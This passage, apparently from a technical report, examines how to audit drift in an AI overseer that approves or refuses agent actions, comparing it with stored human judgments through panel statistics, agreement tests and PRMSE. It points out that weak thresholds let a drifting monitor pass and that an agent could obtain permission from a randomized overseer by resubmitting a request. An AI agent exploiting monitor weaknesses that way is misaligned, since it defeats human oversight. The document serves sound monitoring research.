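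Small panels also make people appear to agree more than they do. By the formula from the earlier worked example, two randomly chosen people differ 48% of the time on a 60–40 item. If the auditor puts the shares from panels of five into the same formula, the average result is only 38%. The auditor can correct this by calculating the share of pairs within each panel that differ. In a panel that splits three to two, six of the ten possible pairs differ, and over many panels the share averages the correct 48%. This works with as few as two answers per item, if the auditor averages over many items and does not rely on the figure for any single item.

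Unanimous panels cause a different problem. If all five people say "permit", the observed share is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though no qualified person could ever refuse. A beta prior avoids this by adding a few imaginary answers to the real ones. The simplest version adds one "permit" and one "refuse", so five out of five becomes six out of seven, or 86%, with a 95% probability that the true share is between 54% and nearly 100%. After 20 unanimous answers, the estimate rises to 95% and the bottom of the range to 84%.

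The auditor has to decide how many imaginary answers to add. In the earlier invented audit of 800 clear and 200 contested items, the true "permit" share averages 94% among items that draw five "permit" answers out of five. Adding one imaginary answer to each side gives an estimate of 86%, which is too low. A prior that matches how widely the shares vary in this audit adds only about a quarter of an answer to each side and gives 95%. An auditor can estimate such a prior from the data as long as many items have two or more answers.

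For three or more options, the equivalent is a Dirichlet prior. Suppose four people permit, one refuses and nobody chooses "ask the user". Adding a third of an answer to each option changes the shares from 80%, 20% and 0% to about 72%, 22% and 6%. Removing the zero also helps because some measures of the distance between two distributions become infinite if the overseer ever gives an answer with a stored share of zero.

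Smoothing makes the estimates more sensible but adds no information about how people judge the item. The auditor should therefore store the raw answers and apply the prior only during analysis, so that someone else can later choose a different prior.

### More items or more answers per item?

Human judgments cost money, so collecting more answers per item usually means covering fewer items. The table below shows this trade-off for an auditor who can afford 5,000 answers, each from a different person. It uses the same invented mixture of clear and contested items.

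| Answers per item | Items | Standard error of the average "permit" share | Standard error for one 60–40 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 49 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 22 points |
| 25 | 200 | 2.9 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 points | 5 points |

The average share is uncertain because the items are a sample, and so are the people who judge each one. If the total number of answers is fixed, the error from sampling people stays the same however the auditor distributes the answers, while the error from sampling items shrinks as the number of items grows. Collecting one answer per item therefore gives the most precise average for the money, although the auditor learns almost nothing about any single item.

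Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend that for comparing translation systems. Professional translators marked the errors in 15 German and 13 Chinese translations of 181 English documents, with three translators rating each document. The researchers simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often a second study agreed with the first on which system was better in every pair where the first had found a statistically significant difference. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

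In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give nearly the opposite advice. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of more than 100,000 online comments, each rated by five people. From these distributions they simulated a large crowd and two models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as the crowd's and one whose answers were slightly distorted. They then looked for how many items and answers a test needed to show reliably that the first model was closer to the crowd.

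Five to ten answers per item were too few for many common measures. One of these was the mean absolute error, which is the gap between a model's average answer and the crowd's average answer on each item, averaged over all items. For this measure, a dataset of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgments in all. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 answers per item could produce a more sensitive test than spreading the answers over more items. When the measure instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the crowd than the other, extra items tended to help more than extra answers.

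A measure based on gaps needs many answers per item because sampling error can hide real drift. Suppose that 60% of people would permit an item, and that an overseer permits it in 60% of its runs before an update and 70% after. The true gap grows from zero to 10 points. If the baseline contains five answers per item, the measured gap averages 17 points before the update, purely because of sampling error, and 20 points after it, so the 10-point drift adds only three points. With 100 answers per item, the average gap grows from 4 points to 10, which is much easier to detect.

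The number 25 should not become a general rule. No available dataset had enough answers per item to show the true shape of the distribution, so Homan and colleagues had to assume one. Their simulated models were also about as variable as the crowd, whereas a real overseer usually repeats its verdict when it judges the same item again. A steadier overseer adds less noise, so the auditor might need fewer human answers than the simulation suggests.

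The translation study's raters were trained experts, and it had at most three ratings per item, so it could not test whether 20 would be useful. It also considered only the order of the systems, which, like the rank correlations for the news videos, cannot show a shift that affects them all. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which found that non-experts needed to give at least 15 ratings per item before the average closely matched the reference score. That study looked at the quality of individual sentences, which may explain why its advice is so different.

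An audit that uses label distributions is closer to the setting of Homan and colleagues, because it compares two versions of an overseer against the same stored human answers to see which is nearer to them. In the earlier example, an overseer switched to "permit" on 50 contested items. With one stored rating per item, about 30 of the verdicts were "refuse" and 20 were "permit". The record would look the same if everyone would refuse on 30 of the items and permit on the other 20, but then the overseer would have made 30 plain errors. The auditor needs more answers per item to tell the two cases apart.

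Part of a drift audit does resemble the translation study, however. To find out how many verdicts have changed since the snapshot, the auditor needs many items but no human answers. If an update changes 2% of verdicts, an anchor set of 50 items will contain one change on average and may easily contain none, while a set of 1,000 will contain about 20. A very small set would therefore be a mistake even if its label distributions were nearly perfect.

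### Why the number of people matters too

The calculations so far assume that every answer comes from a different person. In practice, a few people usually judge many items each, and each person's habits affect all of their answers. Suppose individuals' overall "permit" rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the same five people judge every item, the panel's average leniency has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, and adding items does not reduce it. Two such panels would typically differ by around six points even without drift. With 25 people, each panel's standard error falls to two points.

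*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in real data. The researchers used datasets that identify each rater, including one in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. As in the earlier simulations, the task was to distinguish a model that matched the human answers from a worse one. In the main experiment, the worse model had 30% of its answers randomly altered. They created new datasets by repeatedly drawing items and raters from the original. In one version they drew raters separately for each item, which breaks the link between a person's answers to different items, and in another they kept each person's answers together.

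Keeping each rater's answers together made the test less sensitive. For the safety conversations and the mean absolute error, 1,000 answers in total were still enough, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. On a set of toxicity ratings, where groups of people had judged batches of 20 comments, the total number of answers required doubled for some measures and rose fivefold for others, from 500 to 2,500. These figures are approximate because the researchers tried only a few values, such as 40, 60, 80 and 100 raters. It is more certain that ignoring rater identity in the calculations makes a baseline look more reliable than it is.

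An earlier study by the same group was more encouraging, and Pandita and colleagues summarize it as showing that 1,000 answers or fewer in total can be enough if each item has more than ten. An auditor should be careful with that number, since the amount required depends heavily on the size of the change. When the worse model had 20% of its answers altered instead of 30%, mean absolute error took 2,500 answers to reach statistical significance on the safety conversations, again with each rater's answers kept together. Accuracy against the majority answer did not reach significance even with 50,000. A change in 2% of an overseer's verdicts is much harder to detect than a change of either size. The result also favors keeping distributions, because the measure that failed had discarded the minority answers.

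Having the same person judge related items can make comparisons more stable. Riley and colleagues found that German rankings were about twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when the outputs went to translators without such grouping. With grouping, a strict translator marks down all the systems equally, so the strictness largely cancels out of the comparison. Rater strictness cancels out in a similar way when an auditor compares an old and a new overseer with the same stored answers. When the auditor compares old human answers with new ones, it cancels out only if the same people return, and the auditor can match them up only if the record includes rater codes.

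### Separating items, people and momentary changes

With rater codes, the auditor can also estimate where the disagreement comes from. Chew and colleagues attribute each answer to several influences. Some items are hard for everyone, and some raters are stricter or less careful than others on all items. A rater may also consistently read a particular item differently from everyone else, which the framework treats as an interaction between the rater and the item. Finally, answers vary from moment to moment because of things like tiredness or distraction.

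The record must be structured to separate these influences. If each item goes to a different group of people, an unusually high number of refusals may mean either that the item is risky or that its raters are strict. Having people judge overlapping sets of items makes it possible to tell which. Separating the last two influences requires repeat judgments.

The VariErr results also depend on how an error is defined. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus label as errors, items varied more than annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they instead counted labels that the annotator who gave them later rejected, annotators varied more than items (1.19 and 0.05). An auditor using the first definition would therefore try to improve the items, while one using the second would look at the raters.

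The paper concludes that individual differences describe the task better than a single shared truth, but the evidence is fairly thin. Estimates of how much people vary are unreliable with only four people. In the analysis of how annotators judged one another's labels, the variation between items was almost as large as the variation between judges. The second round asked people whether an existing label and explanation made sense, and agreeing with a label is easier than producing the same one again from scratch. The practical advice is to collect repeat judgments, give people overlapping items and record relevant facts about the raters, such as their expertise. This advice is better supported because it follows from the structure of the problem.

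A modest number of repeats is enough to estimate how often people contradict themselves overall. If the rate is 24%, 200 repeats give a standard error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more if they all come from a few people.

An auditor with 5,000 answers to spend could combine these aims, for example by collecting 30 answers on each of 100 items, two on each of another 900, and 200 repeats. All 1,000 items together would be enough to count changed verdicts and estimate average disagreement, and each of the 100 items with more answers would have a standard error of at most about nine points. Sixty people could do the work with about 83 judgments apiece. The auditor should pick the 100 items at random or by a rule fixed in advance, not because the first two people disagreed about them. Otherwise regression to the mean will make it seem that people have come to agree.

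## How can drift be measured relative to historical disagreement?

In the invented audit of 1,000 permit-or-refuse items, an overseer that always gives the most popular answer contradicts 120 stored answers, while a second person contradicts 172. But this comparison shows only whether the overseer is within the human range at one moment. Measuring drift also requires comparing the overseer with the snapshot, because an overseer that starts well inside the human range can get much worse without leaving it.

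### Scoring against one person at a time

When an item has five stored answers, the auditor can compare the overseer's verdict with the majority answer, or compare it with each of the five and average the results. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends the second method in most cases. If four of the five people permit an action, an overseer that permits it scores 0.8 and one that refuses scores 0.2. Against the majority answer, they would score 1 and 0.

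Measured drift depends on whether the overseer is compared with a panel's majority or with one person at a time. If the overseer in the invented audit reverses 50 of its verdicts, it makes 50 errors against the majority of a very large panel, whether the items are clear or contested. Against one person at a time, the same reversals add about 45 contradictions if they all fall on clear items but only 10 if they all fall on contested ones, as in the earlier worked example.

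The argument for this method defines an overseer's value as its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. Its score against one random person is then an unbiased estimate of that value, and averaging over more people only reduces the noise. Scoring against a majority vote gives a biased estimate because the vote exaggerates support for the popular answer. If 60% of people would permit each item and the overseer always permits, it agrees with a random person 60% of the time but with the majority of a five-person panel 68% of the time, and the second figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. Resnick and colleagues also construct a case in which majority scoring ranks two classifiers in the wrong order.

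Whether the definition is appropriate depends on two properties of the task. Objectivity means that each item has a correct answer regardless of what the raters think. Equanimity means that a wrong answer does the same harm whether the right one was obvious or borderline. Scoring against one person at a time makes sense if either property is absent. If there are no correct answers, an answer can only be scored by its agreement with the raters' range of views. If there are correct answers but no equanimity, the method usefully penalizes mistakes on obvious items more heavily. A hospital might want this, since missing a tumor that 90% of radiologists would have caught exposes it to more liability than missing one that 60% would have caught, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

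If both properties hold, the advice is to find the correct answers by other means, such as a biopsy, because no panel size can guarantee that human answers will rank two classifiers as the truth would. Resnick and colleagues think it is uncommon for both properties to hold when the truth is unavailable, but overseers that approve an agent's actions may be an exception. Whether deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of someone's work is a matter of fact, and the loss is the same whether or not a reviewer could have foreseen it. If the overseer refuses, nobody learns whether the deletion would have done damage. An auditor can test some of these actions on a disposable copy of the user's files. For the rest, human answers may be the only reference available, even though people can make the same mistake.

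Whichever method the auditor chooses, the overseer and the human comparison need the same reference. The undrifted overseer contradicts the majority of five people on about 64 items, and a sixth person would contradict the same majorities on about 134. Comparing the overseer's 64 with the 172 contradictions between two individuals would be misleading, because the reference there is one person rather than a majority of five.

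### How many people an overseer is worth

Rater equivalence expresses an overseer's score as a number of people. The auditor forms panels of one, two, three or more people from the stored answers, combines each panel's answers into one, and scores the result against people who weren't on the panel. The rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores as well as the overseer, or a fractional size if the overseer's score falls between the scores of two panel sizes.

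In one case study, a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was as informative as 7.6 people after its probabilities were adjusted to match observed frequencies, and as 4.2 people without the adjustment. A classifier of news credibility was only as informative as 0.48 people, which is equivalent to asking one person about 48% of the news events and using the overall average for the rest. Net votes on Reddit predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.4 people could, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

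If panels decide by majority vote and the score is simple agreement, one person contradicts another on 172 of the 1,000 items in the invented audit. A panel of two that breaks ties at random does no better, while a panel of three contradicts a fourth person on about 139 items. The undrifted overseer contradicts a person on 120, fewer than a panel of any size would, so its rater equivalence (the size of the panel it matches) is infinite. Reversing ten clear items lowers its rater equivalence to about 14, and reversing 50 lowers it to 2.2.

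The measure is easy to explain to a manager deciding whether to use an overseer, but it is awkward for tracking drift. Large panels of different sizes perform almost equally well, so a small change in a good overseer's score can mean a huge change in the number of people it is equivalent to. The Wikipedia estimate had a wide confidence interval for the same reason. The method also assumes that the chance of each answer to an item stays fixed, which an auditor with an old baseline can't assume.

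### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Two statistical tests use human disagreement to determine whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) requires at least three people who have labeled the same items. The test sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or that person agrees with more of the others. If they tie, both get credit.

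Let ρ<sub>LLM</sub> be the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and ρ<sub>person</sub> the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. The LLM beats that person if ρ<sub>LLM</sub> is greater than ρ<sub>person</sub> − ε by a statistically significant amount. The margin ε gives the LLM an advantage because the LLM is cheaper. In the experiments, ε was 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The test repeats the comparison with each of the other people, corrects for the number of comparisons, and passes the LLM if it beats at least half of all the people.

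Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with at least one type of prompt. They also proved that a judge that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect result under this kind of scoring. They warn that an LLM is unlikely to pass if the annotators disagree a lot, and that it may pass too easily if the annotators are weak.

The margin in that test depends on the type of annotator, not on how much the annotators disagreed. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to measuring performance relative to disagreement. It also drops the requirement that the same people label every item, which few large datasets meet.

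AltRA-Test begins by drawing items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. For each item it draws three human labels, then makes a second copy in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three. It calculates Krippendorff's α for the all-human set (R<sub>h</sub>) and for the mixed set (R<sub>m</sub>). The LLM passes if R<sub>m</sub> + ε is greater than R<sub>h</sub> in at least 95% of many such samples. With panels of three, the margin is

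ε = 0.1 × (1 − R<sub>h</sub>).

Since 1 − R<sub>h</sub> measures how much the people disagree, the LLM may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. The margin is 0.01 if the people's α is 0.9, and 0.06 if it is 0.4. The formula gives larger panels a smaller margin, because replacing one label in ten has less effect than replacing one in three.

The researchers chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the correct answers. With 200 items, simulated LLMs that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and those that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time.

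They then tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every medium, which left 201 pairs of an LLM judge and a dataset. When the models had to reason step by step before answering, 71 pairs passed. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompting technique, although this gave it several chances to pass. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion. In 49 of the 71 passing pairs, the LLM's label raised agreement above the all-human level.

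One of the image datasets came with known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations. This is good evidence that the test works for objective tasks, but an audit of contested judgments has no known correct answers to check against.

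Scaling the margin by disagreement also makes the test easier to pass when people agree less. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once the people's α fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when α is at least 0.2. An LLM can also pass overall while fitting some groups of people badly. Four LLMs passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups when the researchers tested each group separately.

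Both tests help someone decide whether to replace human annotators, and neither includes a comparison over time, so using them to measure drift is an adaptation. The cost argument for a margin does not justify excusing a decline, because the overseer is already in use and is no cheaper than it was at the snapshot.

### The rule in school testing

Testing agencies have long compared machine–human agreement with human–human agreement, and they do so on live tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), software alone scored about 72% of the 9.7 million written answers scored that spring. People scored the rest, including a random sample of about 10%, and some answers received a second human score.

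For most items, the software's scores had to meet three conditions:

- Its quadratic weighted kappa with human scores could be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two people. This version of Cohen's κ penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.
- Its rate of exact agreement could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human rate.
- Its average score had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

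Staff reviewed the figures every day during the testing period, and all the items met the criteria on the full random sample. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 come from a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues and are widely used.

The third condition is the most useful addition for an overseer audit, because software that scores many answers slightly too generously can agree with people quite well and still raise the average score. The Texas system also collected new human scores during the same testing period, so its human standard was never more than a few weeks old, whereas an auditor's stored baseline can become outdated.

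### What a human-sized allowance lets through

The main weakness of all these rules as drift alarms is that they compare the overseer with people, and a good overseer starts far ahead of them. Suppose the overseer in the invented audit reverses its verdicts on 50 clear items, so that it opposes 95% of people on each one. Its contradictions rise only from 120 to about 165, still fewer than the 172 of a fresh human. An auditor who checks only whether the overseer does at least as well as a person will miss the reversals.

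AltRA-Test gives the same result. In this audit, α among the people is 0.66, because they disagree on 17.2% of items and would disagree on 50% by chance. Adding the undrifted overseer raises α to 0.73. Adding the overseer with 50 reversals raises it to 0.67, so that overseer still appears to improve agreement.

The table shows how many clear items the overseer could reverse before failing each rule. The figures are expected values that ignore sampling error, and they assume that half the reversals go in each direction. For the Alternative Annotator Test, they also assume a large panel.

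| Rule | Contradictions at the limit | Clear items reversed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No more contradictions than a second person | 172 | 58 |
| AltRA-Test with its 10% margin | 198 | 86 |
| Texas rule for kappa | 222 | 113 |
| Alternative Annotator Test, no margin | 228 | 120 |
| Alternative Annotator Test, margin of 0.1 | 318 | 220 |

In the last row, the overseer could reverse more than a quarter of the 800 clear items. The tests are still useful for deciding whether to replace an annotator. A person chosen at random also gives an unpopular answer to about 40 of the clear items and many of the contested ones, so a flawed but steady overseer might still be an improvement. However, passing the tests is not evidence that nothing has changed.

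A stricter version of AltRA-Test does not solve the problem. Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence variant, which an LLM fails if it makes agreement much higher or much lower than among people alone. The undrifted overseer raises α by 0.07, about twice the permitted 0.034, so it would fail with enough items. After reversing 50 clear items, it raises α by only 0.01 and would pass, because the errors bring agreement closer to the level among people alone.

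### Comparing the overseer with its own snapshot

The snapshot lets the auditor account for the overseer starting with fewer contradictions than there are between two people. The auditor scores the old and new verdicts against the same stored answers, and here contradictions rise from 120 to 165. Dividing the increase of 45 by the 172 contradictions between two people gives a drift of 26% relative to historical disagreement.

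AltRA-Test can be adapted in the same way. The auditor would make two copies of each sample, replace one human label with the overseer's old verdict in the first copy and its new verdict in the second, and compare the two. The mixed α falls from 0.725 to 0.665, a loss of 17% of the people's disagreement (0.06 out of 0.344). The overseer would reach a 10% limit after reversing about 29 clear items, compared with 86 under the original test. This version is untested, so its rate of false alarms on real overseers is unknown.

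The auditor can establish that the change has moved the overseer away from people by looking only at the items on which the verdict changed. If the verdict changes were unrelated to people's answers, about 25 of the 50 new verdicts would contradict the stored answer, give or take 3.5. In fact, about 47 or 48 would. The null test described earlier shows how many verdicts change from noise alone.

The label distributions show how verdicts have changed, whereas the snapshot alone shows only that they have. The next table compares three possible updates.

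| Change in the overseer | Verdicts changed | Support for old and new verdicts | Extra contradictions | Change in number of permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses clear items, half in each direction | 50 | 95% → 5% | 45 | 0 |
| Switches contested items from refuse to permit | 40 | 60% → 40% | 8 | +40 |
| Reverses contested items, half in each direction | 40 | 60% → 40% | 8 | 0 |

A snapshot without human answers shows 40 or 50 changed verdicts in every row. An auditor could tell the second row from the third by counting permits, but couldn't tell that the first is far more serious.

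Five stored answers per item are enough to show that difference. About 39 of the 50 new verdicts in the first row would match none of the stored answers for their item. If the overseer had instead reversed 50 contested items, about four of the new verdicts would match none.

Casabianca and colleagues examine another way to make a decline more visible, which is to remove the disagreement that no overseer could avoid. Their measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), asks how well a machine's score predicts the average score that many people would give. For permit-or-refuse items, with permit as 1 and refuse as 0, it is

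PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between the verdict and the true permit share) / (variance of the permit share across items).

The auditor doesn't need to know each true share to measure drift. For the undrifted overseer, the average squared gap between the verdicts and individual answers is 0.120. People's variation around the shares accounts for 0.086 of that, which leaves 0.034. After 50 clear reversals, the remainder more than doubles to 0.079, while raw contradictions rise by only 38%. The PRMSE falls from 0.79 to 0.52.

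PRMSE requires more than one human answer for at least a sample of items, to estimate human variation. It also has no accepted threshold and can conflict with the usual measures. Casabianca and colleagues saw one test item with a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average score, both excellent results, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. The lack of a threshold matters less for drift, because the auditor can compare the current PRMSE with its value at the snapshot.

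### Drift in one direction

An overseer can become more lenient without giving any verdict that is unusual by human standards. At the snapshot, the invented overseer permits 100 of the 200 contested items, the ones most people would permit. Suppose that after an update it also permits 40 items that 60% of people would refuse, for a total of 140. Each of its verdicts on the contested items still has at least 40% human support, and total contradictions rise only from 120 to 128.

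The total number of permits reveals the drift. If a different, randomly chosen person judged each contested item, the expected total would be 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 = 100. Each item adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the variance, so the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.24), or 6.9. A total of 140 is 40/6.9 = 5.8 standard deviations above the expected total. Random human raters would almost never produce it, even though many people would agree with any single verdict.

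An auditor with only five answers per item must also allow for error in the permit shares. That raises the standard deviation to 7.6, but the total is still 5.3 standard deviations too high.

The comparison assumes that a different person judges each item. If individuals' permit rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in an earlier example, the number of items permitted by one person who judges all 200 has a standard deviation of about 21. A person who permitted 140 would be 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is lenient but not extraordinary. So the figure of 5.8 shows that the overseer no longer matches the group as a whole, but an individual could still be that lenient. The group is usually the better comparison for an overseer that makes every decision in a system, because a company that relied on human reviewers would have many of them and their habits would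 partly cancel out.

A high total also doesn't prove drift. Suppose that 150 of the contested items lean towards permission and 50 towards refusal. Random human raters would permit 110 on average, but an overseer that always gives the more popular answer would permit 150. Its total would be 5.8 standard deviations above the human average from the first day, before any change in its behavior. The auditor has to compare the new total with the snapshot to learn whether the overseer has drifted.

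The result also depends on which items go into the total. If the auditor applied the Texas rule for average scores to all 1,000 items, the permit rate would rise from 50% to 54%, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, well within the limit of 0.15. On the contested items alone, the rate rises from 50% to 70%, a difference of 0.42. The increase is statistically clear either way, at 4.3 standard deviations for the whole set. A real change concentrated in one kind of item can therefore fall within a limit on the size of the overall change. The auditor should report permits separately for clear and contested items, using groups fixed before the update.

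### Why distances between distributions mislead

A single distance between two label distributions might be simpler than all these counts. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares several such measures. One of them, soft accuracy, takes the smaller of the two shares for each possible answer and adds them up. For a 60–40 split and a 70–30 split, it is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the distributions overlap by 90% and the distance between them is 0.1.

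Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common alternative. It uses logarithms to measure how far each distribution is from the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is most uncertain on the items that divide people most. It is undefined for an overseer that gives the same verdict every time, because that overseer's uncertainty never varies. Kurniawan and colleagues compared measures with people's own preferences and found that a soft measure based on overlap did best, but the relationship was modest.

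If an overseer gives one fixed verdict per item, the overlap distance is the share of people who disagree with that verdict. Averaged over items, this distance equals the score from comparing the overseer with one person at a time, and it has no small-sample bias. The bias arises when both distributions are estimates, such as the answers of an old and a new human panel, or repeated runs of two versions of an overseer whose verdicts vary.

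A distance can't be negative, so random differences don't cancel out when averaged. Suppose two panels of five people judge the same item, and 60% of the population would permit it. The panels' permit shares will differ by 0.24 on average, although nothing has changed. The average difference is still 0.12 with panels of 20 and about 0.06 with panels of 100.

The bias is larger on contested items. Two panels of five differ by only 0.08 on average when 95% of people would give the same answer. An auditor who ranked items by raw distance would therefore find the contested ones at the top and might conclude that people had changed their minds about them, even though sampling error alone would produce the same ranking.

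One correction works with squared differences. For permit shares p₁ and p₂ from two panels of n people, the auditor calculates

(p₁ − p₂)² − p₁(1 − p₁)/(n − 1) − p₂(1 − p₂)/(n − 1).

The last two terms estimate the sampling error and remove it on average. The result can be negative for a single item, so it is useful only as an average over many items.

A resampling test works with any distance. The auditor first calculates the distance between the old and new answers for each item and averages it across items. The auditor then pools each item's old and new answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the average. Repeating this several thousand times gives the distribution of average distances to expect if the date of an answer made no difference. The p-value is the share of shuffled averages at least as large as the real one, and the real average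 minus the mean shuffled average estimates how much of the distance is due to change. An auditor who repeats the test after every update needs a stricter significance threshold.

The invented audit has two panels of five for each of its 1,000 items. If nothing has changed, the average distance between the panels is about 0.11, and this average varies by only about 0.004 from one pair of panels to another. A raw distance of 0.11 would therefore be no evidence of drift, while 0.15 would be strong evidence.

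The auditor should also run the same shuffles on the signed difference, which is the new permit share minus the old one. Suppose people become more lenient and the permit share rises by ten percentage points on every contested item. The average distance over all 1,000 items increases by about 0.002, half its standard error, so the test would probably miss the change. The average signed difference is 0.02, about 3.4 times its standard error. The auditor still needs both tests because changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the signed difference.

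Shuffling individual answers is valid only if different people judged different items. If five people judged every item in the first round and another five judged every item in the second, the auditor must move each person's answers as a block. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value for a shift in one direction is 1/252, or 0.004, however many items there are. If the same five people judged both rounds, the auditor swaps the old and new answers of some of them, which gives only 32 combinations and a smallest p-value of 0.03.

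## Must an overseer reproduce the spread of human views, or only stay within it?

An overseer that permits or refuses actions only has to stay within the spread of human views, meaning that a reasonable share of people would give the same verdict. It has to reproduce the spread when its output must represent what a group of people would say, which means giving each answer as often as people do over repeated runs. An overseer that always gives the same verdict on a contested item can stay within the spread but can't reproduce it.

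### Two overseers and a 60–40 item

Suppose 60% of qualified people would permit an action and 40% would refuse. One overseer always permits it, while another permits it at random in 60% of runs.

| | Always permits | Permits in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human split | 40 points | 0 points |
| Chance of agreeing with a random person | 60% | 52% |
| Chance that two runs differ | 0% | 48% |

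The random overseer matches the human split but agrees with people less often than the steady one does, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. It also leaves to chance whether the action goes ahead, which most users don't want. The steady overseer is 40 points away from the human split, yet 60% of people would support every verdict it gives.

To judge whether an overseer stays within the spread, the auditor has to choose how much support a verdict needs. If the minimum is 20% of people, both answers are acceptable on this item, but only "permit" is acceptable on an item that 95% of people would permit. If the auditor has collected response sets, as Guerdan and colleagues propose, the share of people who would accept the verdict is a better measure of support than the share who would choose it.

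Copying the human split does the most harm on clear items. In the invented audit, an overseer that copied the split would answer each item like a person picked at random. In every round, it would disagree with 95% of people on about 40 clear items, and about 172 verdicts would change between runs even if the overseer had not drifted. An agent could also exploit the randomness by repeating a request. If 95% of people would refuse an action, an overseer that copies them permits it in 5% of runs, so an agent that submits the request 14 times has a 51% chance of getting permission at least once.

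Reproducing the spread of human views has some merit, though. An overseer that always gives the most common answer can permit many more contested actions than a pool of human reviewers would, as the earlier count of permits showed. Each verdict would be defensible, but the minority view would never prevail. Refusing some of these actions at random would restore the human total without improving any single decision. It would make more sense to refer contested cases to the user or write a clearer rule for them, but someone would first have to identify them.

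An overseer can give a fixed verdict and separately estimate how people would split on the case. A company needs that estimate if it wants to send contested cases to human reviewers, use a model in place of a survey, or generate training labels that reflect a range of opinion.

### How well models predict human splits

On many tasks, recent models seem to stay within the human range. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 LLMs with three doctoral students on 14 political science tasks. Every model except an older, weaker one agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another.

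Models are much worse at reproducing the split. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) compared people's judgments of emotion with 640,000 responses from four LLMs. Half the responses concerned 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labeled with 28 categories, such as "annoyance" or "gratitude". Each model judged each comment 40 times across four temperature settings, which control how random its output is. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59, where 0 is a perfect match. A small model that other researchers had trained on the same collection of comments scored 0.30.

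With so few people per comment, even a perfect model would not have scored zero. But the LLMs also scored between 0.31 and 0.56 on comments where everyone had chosen the same emotion, while the small trained model scored 0.10. So the LLMs often chose a different emotion from people, as well as failing to show disagreement. Their answers varied somewhat more on the comments that divided people, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained model.

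More randomness would not fix this. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini, although it helped the two open models more. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 14 benchmarks, measuring the distance between the probabilities a judge assigns to each rating and the human ratings. For the main judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.565 (on a different scale from the emotion study). Flattening or sharpening the probabilities reduced it to 0.476. A more flexible correction, learned from human ratings, could also move probability from one rating to another and reduced it to 0.377. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal state at one layer, reduced it to 0.352. A fixed adjustment to the judge's output therefore achieved most of the improvement, so much of the mismatch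 must follow a regular pattern.

Repeated sampling may also be the wrong way to estimate the split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling with asking the model what proportion of people would give each answer. They tested models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In 120 comparisons, the stated proportion was closer to the human split 92.5% of the time on random items and 98.3% on contested ones. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority answer. An auditor who wants both a verdict and an estimate of the split should probably ask for them separately.

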